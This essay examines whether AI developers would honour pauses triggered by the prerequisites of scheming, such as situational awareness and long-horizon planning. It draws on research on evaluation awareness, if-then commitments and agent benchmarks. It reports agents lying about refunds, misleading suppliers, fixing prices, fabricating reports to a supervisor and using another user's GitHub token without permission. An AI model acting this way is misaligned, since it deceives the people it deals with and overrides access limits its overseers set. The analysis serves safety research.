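# Pausing AI development at the prerequisites of deception: the commercial obstacle

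## What a prerequisite-based pause is, and the commercial objection to it

A prerequisite-based pause is a commitment by an AI developer to stop training or deploying a model when it shows the capabilities that deception would require, before anyone has seen it misbehave. Such proposals address the worry that an AI system could behave well under observation and differently afterwards. If tests cannot expose such a system, a developer who waits for evidence of deception may wait forever, so the developer has to act on something that appears earlier. The main practical difficulty is commercial, because the capabilities that would trigger a pause are also selling points of AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision. These capabilities are chiefly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to plan over long stretches of work.

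### Scheming, and why tests may miss it

Developers train a model partly by rewarding outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks. A model may score well because its goals match those of its developers, or because it has other goals and behaving well in training and tests is the best way to pursue them later. Researchers call the second case scheming, or deceptive alignment. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares it to a politician campaigning for office or a job candidate professing enthusiasm for the company's product. Carlsmith reserves the term "scheming" for models that behave well in training in order to gain power. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply it to any covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, including goals a model acquires after training.

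None of this requires a conscious machine. The diesel cars in the Volkswagen emissions scandal ran software that detected tests and switched to a low-emission mode, and nobody thinks the cars wanted anything. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses that case as an analogy, then works through the arithmetic of an AI that does the same.

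In their example, a company has built a coding assistant and puts the chance that it is misaligned (that it has goals its developers did not intend) at 50 percent. The company will release the assistant, for 10,000 uses, only if it never writes insecure code in 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random on 1 percent of tasks, its chance of passing every test is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real jobs and has goals that concern only the real jobs, it passes every test, as an aligned assistant would, and the odds stay even no matter how many tests the company runs.

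The difference lies in evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. When Kovařík and colleagues remove that ability, testing works fairly well. In the simplest version of their model, a misaligned assistant does best by misbehaving about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37 percent chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it can then plant about ten vulnerabilities. With partial awareness, if real jobs often contain a giveaway that no test contains, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one, so adding tests does not help.

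These are toy models, as their authors say, and they assume an AI that is competent and consistent in its strategy. Real AI systems have been clumsier. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, for example, wrote that it suspected it was being tested, in reasoning that its evaluators could read. Carlsmith also points out that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to play along, which may lower its performance and so count against it in training. Developers therefore cannot rule out an invisible onset, but nobody has shown that it is what normally happens.

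### Which prerequisites a test can reach

A prerequisite, in this debate, is something a model must have before it can scheme, though having it does not show that the model does. Carlsmith gives three:

- Situational awareness: the model understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process rewards, and the basic nature of the world around it.
- Beyond-episode goals: the model cares about what happens after the episode, which is the stretch of time over which training actively pushes it to do well.
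- Good performance as a route to power: the model believes that scoring well in training will win more power, for itself or for other AIs, and that this power will serve its longer-term goals.

Situational awareness is a capability that covers a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train and test it, and the circumstances it is acting in. It includes self-locating information, meaning which model it is and where and when it is running. A tester can ask a model about all this and mark the answers. Motives, such as goals that outlast the episode or the pursuit of high scores for the sake of power, are harder to test this way because a model that has them would give the same answers as a well-behaved model.

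Hubinger (2023), a researcher at Anthropic who had helped to draft its safety policy, makes the same distinction in *RSPs are pauses done right*. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, and Hubinger thought careful engineering could make such evaluations reliable. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would in fact try, and he wrote that nobody yet knew how to run one robustly. This has not changed much since. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output and judged those for strategic deception to be still at an early stage. Their example is a chatbot that falsely tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The chatbot may lack the facts, may have learned to agree with people, or may be keeping the user engaged for its own ends, and its output is the same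 in each case.

Balesni and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. The probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome is the product of three terms:

P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

Capability tests help show whether a model can scheme, but whether it will depends on its motives. The paper considers the science of assessing motives too immature to be the main basis of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can still argue for safety by showing that the model is very unlikely to scheme because it lacks the necessary awareness or reasoning. A prerequisite-based pause applies when the developer can no longer make that argument.

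Carlsmith assumes in his list that the model can plan. Kovařík and colleagues make this assumption explicit by naming strategic reasoning as a prerequisite alongside misalignment and situational awareness. In commercial agents, strategic reasoning appears as two skills. Context modelling means working out who is involved in a task, what they know and want, and what they will notice. Long-horizon planning means choosing and sustaining actions toward a goal over many steps, hours or days. This second skill is often measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

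A model can have every one of these skills and no hidden goal. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human model trained by the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long-horizon tasks. This is one philosopher's subjective estimate, but a developer who accepted it and stopped at the prerequisites would have about a 75 percent chance of shelving a model that was not scheming.

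### If-then commitments

The pause is modelled on what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls an if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. In his example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help from it. The commitment requires little of a developer before the capability appears, so people who disagree about when or whether it will appear can all sign. By the time Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework that links capability thresholds to safeguards or pauses.

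The trigger is the measured result that obliges the developer to act, and the threshold is the level of the measured capability at which that obligation begins. Karnofsky recommends a buffer between the threshold and the danger, so that developers act when tests suggest the capability is near. A prerequisite is attractive as a trigger for much the same reason, since it should appear before the failure. Tests for it should also still be reliable while the model is poor at recognising tests.

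Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley propose such a trigger in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). They assume that nobody can yet detect the deception of evaluators directly with enough confidence, so they measure situational awareness instead. A model that guesses will tell a test from real use half the time. If a model does so with a probability of 60 percent or more, and there is no strong evidence that its goals are sound, they recommend that its developer stop scaling (training larger or more capable versions) and handle the model with serious caution. They call the number preliminary and acknowledge that a model already trying to hide its awareness could stay below it by answering at random, which would keep its score at 50 percent.

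Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six triggers, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and the automation of AI research, but not situational awareness. One of his criteria may explain the omission. He says the mitigations should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their downsides, including the delay to whatever good the model would have done, and he calls this a high bar. A capability found in both harmless and dangerous models is harder to justify as a trigger than the ability to guide a novice in producing a pathogen, because most of the pauses it causes might be unnecessary.

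### What a pause would stop

The word "pause" can refer to a halt in training, in release or in internal use. These burden the developer in different ways and prevent different things. A halt in training delays the next model but leaves the current one on sale. A halt in release keeps a finished model from customers, so the developer earns nothing from a model it has already paid to build. A halt in internal use stops the developer's own engineers from using the model, which slows research and, where models help to build their successors, also delays the next model.

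Halting release alone would leave much of the risk from scheming unaddressed. In several scenarios that Balesni and colleagues describe, a model causes harm inside the company before any customer has access, by poisoning its successor's training data, sabotaging safety research, or copying itself to servers it controls. In his weapons example, Karnofsky says that a developer without adequate security should not even store the model. The Berkeley trigger halts training and leaves other decisions to caution.

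How long a pause lasts matters as much as what it covers. Hubinger argues that anyone who calls for a pause should name the condition that would end it. That condition is at least easy to state for a pause triggered by weapons capabilities, which could end once the developer had better security and safeguards that users could not bypass through prompting. A pause over scheming could end only with evidence about the model's motives, which tests cannot yet supply, so a developer who stopped at the prerequisites would not know when it could resume.

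### The objection, step by step

The commercial objection grants that a pause might be wise and denies that it would happen. It runs as follows:

1. The prerequisites of scheming are useful, because they make models better at work that customers pay for.
2. Developers therefore build them on purpose.
3. A developer that stops when they appear forfeits revenue to rivals that carry on.
4. So the developer will break its promise, or will place the threshold where it does not bind.

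Some people who take scheming seriously support the claim about usefulness. Carlsmith expects advanced systems that do real tasks on the live internet to have situational awareness by default, because it is very useful for those tasks. The claim would be false if models could do the valuable work without situational awareness. Even if true, it wouldn't support the objection if the useful part of that awareness could be separated from the dangerous part. An agent that manages a calendar has to know the date and its user's habits, but it is much less clear that it has to know how its developer tests it. If customers pay for one level of awareness and scheming requires a higher one, a pause threshold could be set between the two at very little commercial cost.

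The objection assumes that developers build these capabilities deliberately. Carlsmith says that developers might actively train situational awareness into their models and expects incentives to train for long horizons. Kovařík and colleagues note that leading companies have announced autonomous assistants, and even superintelligence, as their aim. This assumption would be false if the prerequisites were by-products that developers did not seek and would not miss. A developer could then train them out, or at least stop adding to them, and would seldom reach the point that triggers a pause. If nobody can remove the by-products, the objection still holds with a small change, because developers would reach that point anyway and stopping would cost just as much.

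A pause hurts a developer's revenue only if customers have somewhere better to go. The usual measure is the run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. A pause need not hurt it if rivals stop too, under a law or an agreement, if the developer is far enough ahead to wait, if the pause is short, or if it covers something customers do not see. Executives evidently do not rely on any of these conditions. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

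The conclusion also requires that nothing else makes the developer keep its promise. Economists call a promise credible when others can expect the promiser to keep it because doing so will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. A prerequisite-based pause tends to fail that test. Hubinger sees an advantage in conditional commitments because companies give up possible future value more readily than value they already hold. That makes such promises easy to sign, but by the time the condition for pausing is met, the future value has become present revenue. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, conceded in 2024 that one should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early versions include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's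 RSP v3.0* records that he later led the work on the policy that replaced Anthropic's pledge.

The conclusion would be false if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the revenue from breaking it. A regulator could impose such a penalty, and customers, employees or investors might too if they could see the breach. Outsiders can see a broken pledge, but it is much harder for them to tell when a company has crossed a capability threshold and chosen not to say so. According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy was that the old one gave it an incentive not to say it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

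## Why self-knowledge, context modelling and planning make agents worth paying for

The commercial objection starts from the claim that the prerequisites of scheming make models better at paid work. According to *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), a system must be able to perceive the world and itself, plan strategically, and carry out the plan before it can deceive anyone. An agent that books travel or repairs software needs the same capabilities. Researchers have measured how much customers gain from each capability, but much better for some than for others.

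### Why a useful assistant would know its own situation

Carlsmith uses a robot butler to show why an agent needs to know about itself and its situation. The robot has to know where its body is so it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so it can schedule appointments, and what its own abilities are so it can judge which jobs it can take on. Carlsmith does not expect the next advanced AI systems to be robots, so he also considers a program that performs tasks on its user's computer. This assistant still needs to know whose emails it is answering, what day it is and what its actions will affect. Its developer would probably train it in settings that supply this information. If it can also browse the live internet, it can read about the company that built it and how that company trains its models.

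The butler example shows what developers will do by default, but not that they have no choice. Most of what the butler needs to know is mundane, and the knowledge that matters for scheming is a by-product of its internet access. Carlsmith himself thought that coding, now a major use of agents, might require much less awareness of this kind.

In *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk to other researchers, Cotra (2023) gave a reason to expect self-knowledge even if no customer asks for it. Training rewards a model for predicting text and then for producing answers that people rate highly. The text describes a world that includes AI models, the companies that make them and the people who rate them, so a model that understands these predicts better. It also gets higher ratings, because raters judge an answer partly by their idea of how an AI model should behave. For example,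 if a user asks about the events of 2023 and the model's training data ends in 2022, the most helpful reply is that it does not know because its training finished too early. A developer who rewards that reply over an invented one is rewarding the model for a true statement about its own training.

Cotra also expected developers to give models more information about the models' circumstances over time, because this would make them "more valuable to us in most cases". There was little evidence when she spoke. Models in early 2023 could state that they were AI models but could not reliably write code that called themselves through OpenAI's API. Two years later, Claude 3.7 produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, which is the sort of development she had in mind.

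Carlsmith had already made a broader argument that also covers planning in his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns systems that combine advanced capability with planning and "strategic awareness", meaning a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power in the real world would involve. He argued that people might build such systems because they would be useful, because they might be the easiest to build with the techniques available, or because planning and awareness might emerge as by-products of general sophistication. He put the probability of strong incentives to build and deploy them at 80 percent, assuming they become possible and affordable by 2070. This is a subjective estimate about systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much awareness an office assistant needs.

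### Knowing which jobs to take

An agent that attempts a job it cannot do wastes its customer's money and may leave problems to fix. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict such failures. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved from one to the next.

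The researchers then put a price on the skill. They offered each model a series of nine work contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for a failed one, and they chose the contracts so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each. The expected profit on a contract is:

P(accept and succeed) − P(accept and fail)

Each model was offered a series of contracts, half of which it could complete. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the contracts it could complete and earn an average of 50 cents per offer. After each job, the model was told whether it had succeeded, so it could adjust. Over 512 series, GPT-4.1 hardly adjusted and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about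 half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose.

Sonnet made more profit because it turned down more of the contracts it was unsure about, although it became no better at telling good contracts from bad ones. This can be profitable even when a model's judgement is mediocre. If a model accepts half the contracts and can do two thirds of those, it earns 0.33 − 0.17, or about 17 cents per contract offered. The experiment therefore shows that a little self-knowledge is worth money to an agent that acts on it, but not that the models had much. The researchers had also switched off the models' hidden reasoning to make sure that the models made their estimates before doing the work.

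In a further experiment, Barkan and colleagues used longer jobs and left reasoning on for some of the models. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked through 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and stated their confidence after every call. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task, but for most models the estimates did not improve, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. A customer would want an agent to ask for help when a job is going badly, but an agent has no reason to ask if its confidence is rising.

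Companies were already selling these models as coding agents, so customers evidently pay for agents with poor self-knowledge, though better self-knowledge would make the agents more valuable. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and their successors may be better calibrated.

The same improvement would also matter for safety. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent ordered to carry out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can predict which steps would fail and expose it. A model that tried to hide its ability by aiming for a low test score would need to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, probably by enough for evaluators to notice.

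### Budgeting searches and memory

The clearest measured gain comes from a simpler kind of self-knowledge, which is knowing how many tool calls remain. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. The agents could use each tool a limited number of times but were not told how many uses they had left. They tended to stop early, either because they had found an answer that looked good enough or because they seemed stuck, so raising the limit did little. Without retraining the models, the researchers added a short guideline at the start and, after every tool result, a count of the calls used and remaining.

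With a limit of 100 calls per tool, this note improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. The gains ran from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and some were small compared with the variation between runs. The effect on cost is easier to see in the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
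|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without the note | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Without the note | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With the note | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The agent with the note matched the accuracy of an agent with ten times its limit and cost 31 percent less. Liu and colleagues emphasise this comparison, which is fair for a customer who wants the higher accuracy. The case is weaker for a customer who wants the cheapest correct answer. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about 79 cents per correct answer for the agent with the limit of 100, 53 cents for the agent with the note, and 50 cents for the plain agent with a limit of 10.

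Anthropic has trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to track how much of their context window remains, an ability that its documentation page *Context windows* calls "context awareness". A context window is the text that a model can refer to at one time, including its own output. Claude receives the size of the window at the start of a conversation and an update on the remaining space after each tool call. The company compares a model without this information to a contestant on a cooking show without a clock, and recommends the feature for long agent sessions.

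This is direct evidence that a developer has trained a form of self-knowledge into a product because it helps with long tasks. However, Anthropic gives no figure for the improvement, and its list of models with the feature omits larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The self-knowledge is also very limited, since an agent can know that it has 40 searches or half its memory left without knowing anything about how its developer tests it.

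### Serving one user, on one date, with certain permissions

The value of context modelling is harder to measure because many errands are impossible without it. An assistant told to "move my meeting to Thursday" has to know today's date, which meeting the user means, who else will attend and whether it has permission to change their calendars. An experiment that withheld these facts would mostly measure how often the assistant guessed wrong. Context modelling is clearly valuable in such cases, but there is no figure comparable to the 31 percent saving.

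Failures give some idea of what buyers need. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article on the model's release in early 2026, describes a test in which researchers asked the model to submit a code change on the software platform GitHub without giving it the credentials it needed. The model found another user's personal access token, which works like a password, and used it without permission rather than asking for access. It understood its surroundings well enough to find the token and see what it was for, but it either failed to consider whose token it was or disregarded this.

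No company could safely give an agent access to its employees' accounts if the agent couldn't keep track of who had authorised what. Buyers therefore have reason to want context modelling for security as well as convenience. This complicates any pause that context modelling would trigger, since a model that is poor at it may be riskier to deploy.

The skill extends to what other people know and want. A customer service agent that recognises a misunderstanding can clear it up. An agent negotiating with a supplier can use the same skill to work out which claims the supplier cannot check.

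### Keeping a long job on course

Planning has the most direct link to what customers pay for, because an agent that can work unsupervised for hours saves someone hours of work. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents in simulated and real businesses, built a benchmark called Vending-Bench in 2025 to measure this ability. The agent runs a vending machine. Each step, such as ordering drinks or setting a price, is easy, but doing it sensibly for months is hard.

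According to Steel.dev, which maintains a directory of agent benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini turned a profit in most of their runs on the original version. But every model also had runs that failed, in which the agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then go into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the agent's working memory filling up, and the agents had external memory tools with no storage limit, so more storage would not have prevented them. The failing agents could not retrieve the right information and keep reasoning sensibly about it, which they needed to do to make a profit.

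### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs later made the test harder. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarizes the rules of the second version. The agent starts with $500 and must run the business for a simulated year. It pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days. The year's fees total $730, so an agent that does nothing will fail before the year ends. To earn money, it searches the web for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, while demand varies with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers go out of business and customers ask for refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains in *Vending-Bench 2* that a model's headline score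 is its average over five runs.

All three capabilities help the agent make money. The agent learns from its instructions that it can hold about 69,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in working memory and that the system will cut older material. It can use this self-knowledge by writing notes and reminders for itself. It has to plan so that it reorders before the machine is empty, allowing for late deliveries. In negotiations, it benefits from modelling what a supplier believes and how badly the supplier wants the sale.

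In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average final balance of $8,017.59, up from the $5,478.16 of the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* also relays Andon Labs' report that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not, misled suppliers about its purchase history and tried to coordinate prices with competitors. Futurism gives matching balances and describes a price-fixing cartel in Arena mode, the competitive version of the test, in which several agents run machines at the same location.

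Claude Opus 5 did better still in July 2026, with an average of about $11,182, but reports differ on the conditions under which it earned this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the figure to a year of competitive operation in which the model invented rival supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that the record $11,181.87 was the average of five runs in which Opus 5 operated alone. It gives a separate result for an Arena round on 24 July, in which Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

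TechFeed's version is more likely to be right, because Andon Labs scores the solo test by averaging five runs. It also changes what the episode shows, because the solo record and the broken agreements came from different runs. The solo test has no rivals to make agreements with, so that part of the misconduct came from Arena mode, where Opus 5 came second. The news story that TechFeed was summarising nevertheless had a headline about Opus 5 colluding "to win".

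### Whether the deception made the money

If these agents were profitable because they deceived people, a developer that trained its models to be honest would lose sales. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* seems to suggest this, since it describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all lied about refunds, formed cartels or used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and did none of the other things.

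But the company found another possible reason for the lower profit. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at the same setting, so it had to compress its working memory more than twice as often. Each compression risks losing details that matter in a business with thousands of messages. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on a separate benchmark, Blueprint-Bench 2, which suggests that its better behavior doesn't fully explain the lower profit.

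A result from April 2026 suggests that profit does not require deceit. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was citing Andon Labs' results, but he had an obvious interest in the comparison.

The better behaviour did not last in Anthropic's next models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer who depended on it for stock, so it could control his prices. In other business simulations the company ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

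These results suggest that the skills behind the profit also make deceptive dealing possible, and that models differ in how much they use those skills to deceive. None of the results shows how much of the profit came from deception. Measuring that would require running the same model many times with and without permission to lie, with all other settings the same.

### What the simulation leaves out

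The instructions push the agent toward ruthlessness. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an order to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". An employee given that order might also cut corners, and a company deploying an agent would normally write more careful instructions. The score counts only the final balance, so refusing a refund is pure gain. The business also ends after one simulated year, so the test leaves out consequences that lying would have in a real business, such as later action by angry suppliers or a competition authority.

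Manthorpe also reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. A model may treat a lie to an imaginary supplier as a legitimate move in a game, like a bluff in poker, and behave differently with a real supplier. It could also behave better in a simulation because it suspects that evaluators are watching.

The numbers from real vending machines have so far been much smaller. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, involving six language models, that had taken just over $14,000 in total from more than 500 users. The company notes that these are sales, not profits. Seven machines are too few to show whether agents that do well in the simulation would also make money from real customers.

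Opus 4.6 lied to outsiders to carry out its assigned task, which is not scheming in the sense of hiding goals from the developer. The test shows that an agent can combine context modelling and long-horizon planning to mislead someone when this serves its task. Whether it would mislead its developer for its own purposes depends on motives that the test does not measure.

### When the person deceived is the boss

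Another experiment, *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), studied agents that mislead the person they work for. In it, 11 models each played a consultant to a startup and were given 14 linked tasks, from market research to a launch plan. A second model played the supervisor. It gave feedback, allowed up to three attempts at each task and kept a running score of its trust in the consultant, satisfaction with the work and comfort with the relationship. Unexpected events added pressure. They ranged from mild ones, such as a gap in the survey data, to severe ones, such as the loss of all the data, which left the consultant to admit the problem or invent results. After the last task, a third model reviewed the whole history and marked the deceptive exchanges.

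The rates ranged from 21.4 percent of exchanges for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3 percent for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was making things up. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give precise references. The model replied that it had "internalized" the requirement, but it continued to cite incorrectly.

Some of the deception was visible only over a longer stretch of work. The auditing model found 7.1 percent more instances when given the whole history than when given only the step right after each event. The longer jobs that customers are buying therefore give an agent more room to mislead and make deception harder for the customer to notice.

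In this study, models that deceived more received lower scores for trust, satisfaction and comfort. The deceptive vending agents, by contrast, made record profits. One difference is that the vending agents mostly lied to suppliers and customers, at their expense and for their owner's gain, while the consultant lied to its own supervisor, who also judged its work. Developers have a commercial reason to train out lying to supervisors, since few customers will renew a subscription to an agent that fabricates its reports.

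However, the supervisor never saw the auditor's verdict, so it could lower its trust only over problems it noticed itself. Some models may also have both fabricated more and done poorer work because they were weaker, in which case deception did not cause all of the dissatisfaction. Xu and colleagues show that a supervisor marks down models that often mislead it in ways it can sense, but their results give no reason to think that market pressure would remove undetected deception, which is the kind a prerequisite-based pause exists to address.

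### What buyers gain and what they spend

A higher benchmark score does not always benefit the firm that pays for the agent. A coding agent, for example, speeds up only the writing of code. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and those steps take as long as before. Firms may also need time to reorganise around a new tool.

The commercial objection depends on what customers spend, though, and their spending can exceed their returns for years. A developer that charges by the token earns money from the code an agent writes, even if nobody uses the program. Firms may also buy agents because they expect the next models to be better, or because they fear falling behind competitors. If they go long enough without seeing returns, some of those firms will cut back, and a developer that paused would then have less revenue to lose.

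## Whether the useful capability can be kept without the dangerous one

A pause would cost a developer little revenue if it were triggered only by the part of situational awareness that scheming requires and customers do not pay for. A developer might even be able to train that part out. Both options work only if this part can be separated in practice from the self-knowledge that customers pay for.

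### Sorting self-knowledge by market value

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of scheming research, distinguishes general knowledge about the world from the ability to apply it to one's own situation. A model may know how companies test language models without ever concluding that it is being tested now.

The components can be sorted by what a customer and a schemer would each do with them:

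| What the model knows | Use to a customer | Use to a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own abilities | Declines jobs it would fail | Predicts which steps would expose it |
| Its tools and remaining budget | Finishes long jobs at lower cost | Knows what it is able to do |
| The date, the user and its permissions | Acts for the right person at the right time | Can notice details that look staged |
| Which model it is | Answers questions about itself correctly | Can apply what it has read about its developer |
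| Whether this is a test | Little | Knows when to behave well |
| How its outputs are scored | Little, outside AI development | Knows what good behaviour looks like to the scorer |
| How training changes it | Little, outside AI development | Can try to protect its goals from training |

A trigger tied to the last three rows of the table would cost developers the least. But the exception for AI development matters, because developers use their own models to build new ones. An engineer who wants help designing a training run needs a model with knowledge of rewards and weight updates. This knowledge is general, but a model that can also identify itself can apply it to its own training.

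Existing tests do not separate the useful capability from the dangerous one. The Situational Awareness Dataset, published in 2024, has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page lists these as facts, introspection, stages, self-recognition, anti-imitation, influence and id-leverage. Some questions ask a model to tell testing from deployment, which is close to what a scheming model needs to do. Others test what the model knows about itself, which a customer might want it to know. A threshold on the total score would therefore penalise both abilities.

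### The coding exception

Carlsmith gave coding as an example of work that may need little situational awareness. A coding agent has to know what the program should do, how the existing code works and which commands it may run, but it does not obviously have to know who trained it or whether its current job is a test. He suggested that some safety work might be similar, including interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) and fixing security vulnerabilities. He called avoiding situational awareness an important path to explore but did not want to rely on it.

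Some evidence supports him. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task as described. They confirmed it in only about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. The agent evidently did nearly all its work without writing about who might be checking it, although the method would miss reasoning it didn't write down.

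Developers train coding agents partly by running automatic checks on their code, and a model that anticipates the checks will score better. In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, a model given a programming task it could not complete reasoned about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch it getting around the requirements. A careful programmer also thinks about tests she cannot see, because this helps her write code that works in unmentioned cases. An automatic check cannot easily reward that habit without also rewarding a model for guessing what the check will miss. Customers may therefore receive an agent that thinks about its scorer even if they have no use for one.

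### Training on text that leaves AI out

One reader of Carlsmith's report proposed training a model only on text written before modern AI, perhaps with a cutoff at the year 2000, and teaching it in later training that it is a human. A more capable model could infer more from less information, so it might need an earlier cutoff.

Researchers with other aims have built something close to this. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that learned from English text written before 1931. The researchers compared it with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on modern web pages. Talkie did about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Its coding was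 much worse. When shown example Python functions, models of this kind wrote no correct programs except one-line programs and small modifications of the examples.

A model with a cutoff at 2000 would lose less capability than talkie. Part of talkie's handicap comes from badly scanned books. In a controlled test, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Text up to 2000 would also include decades of software. But a coding agent with that cutoff would not know any programming library released since, and its customers use those every day. The historical models compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) have cutoffs between 1875 and 1930 and at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much capability a commercial-scale model would lose.

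Some material from after the cutoff also slipped past the filter, so talkie knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues then used Claude models to grade talkie's replies and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this AI feedback inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. A developer would need far more of this training to turn such a model into a product.

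### Filtering by subject

A milder approach keeps modern text and removes documents about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their filter looked for terms connected with AI and for hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. They gave the models written scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served goals such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered data chose that action 45 percent of the time, and the filtered model chose it 31 percent of the time.

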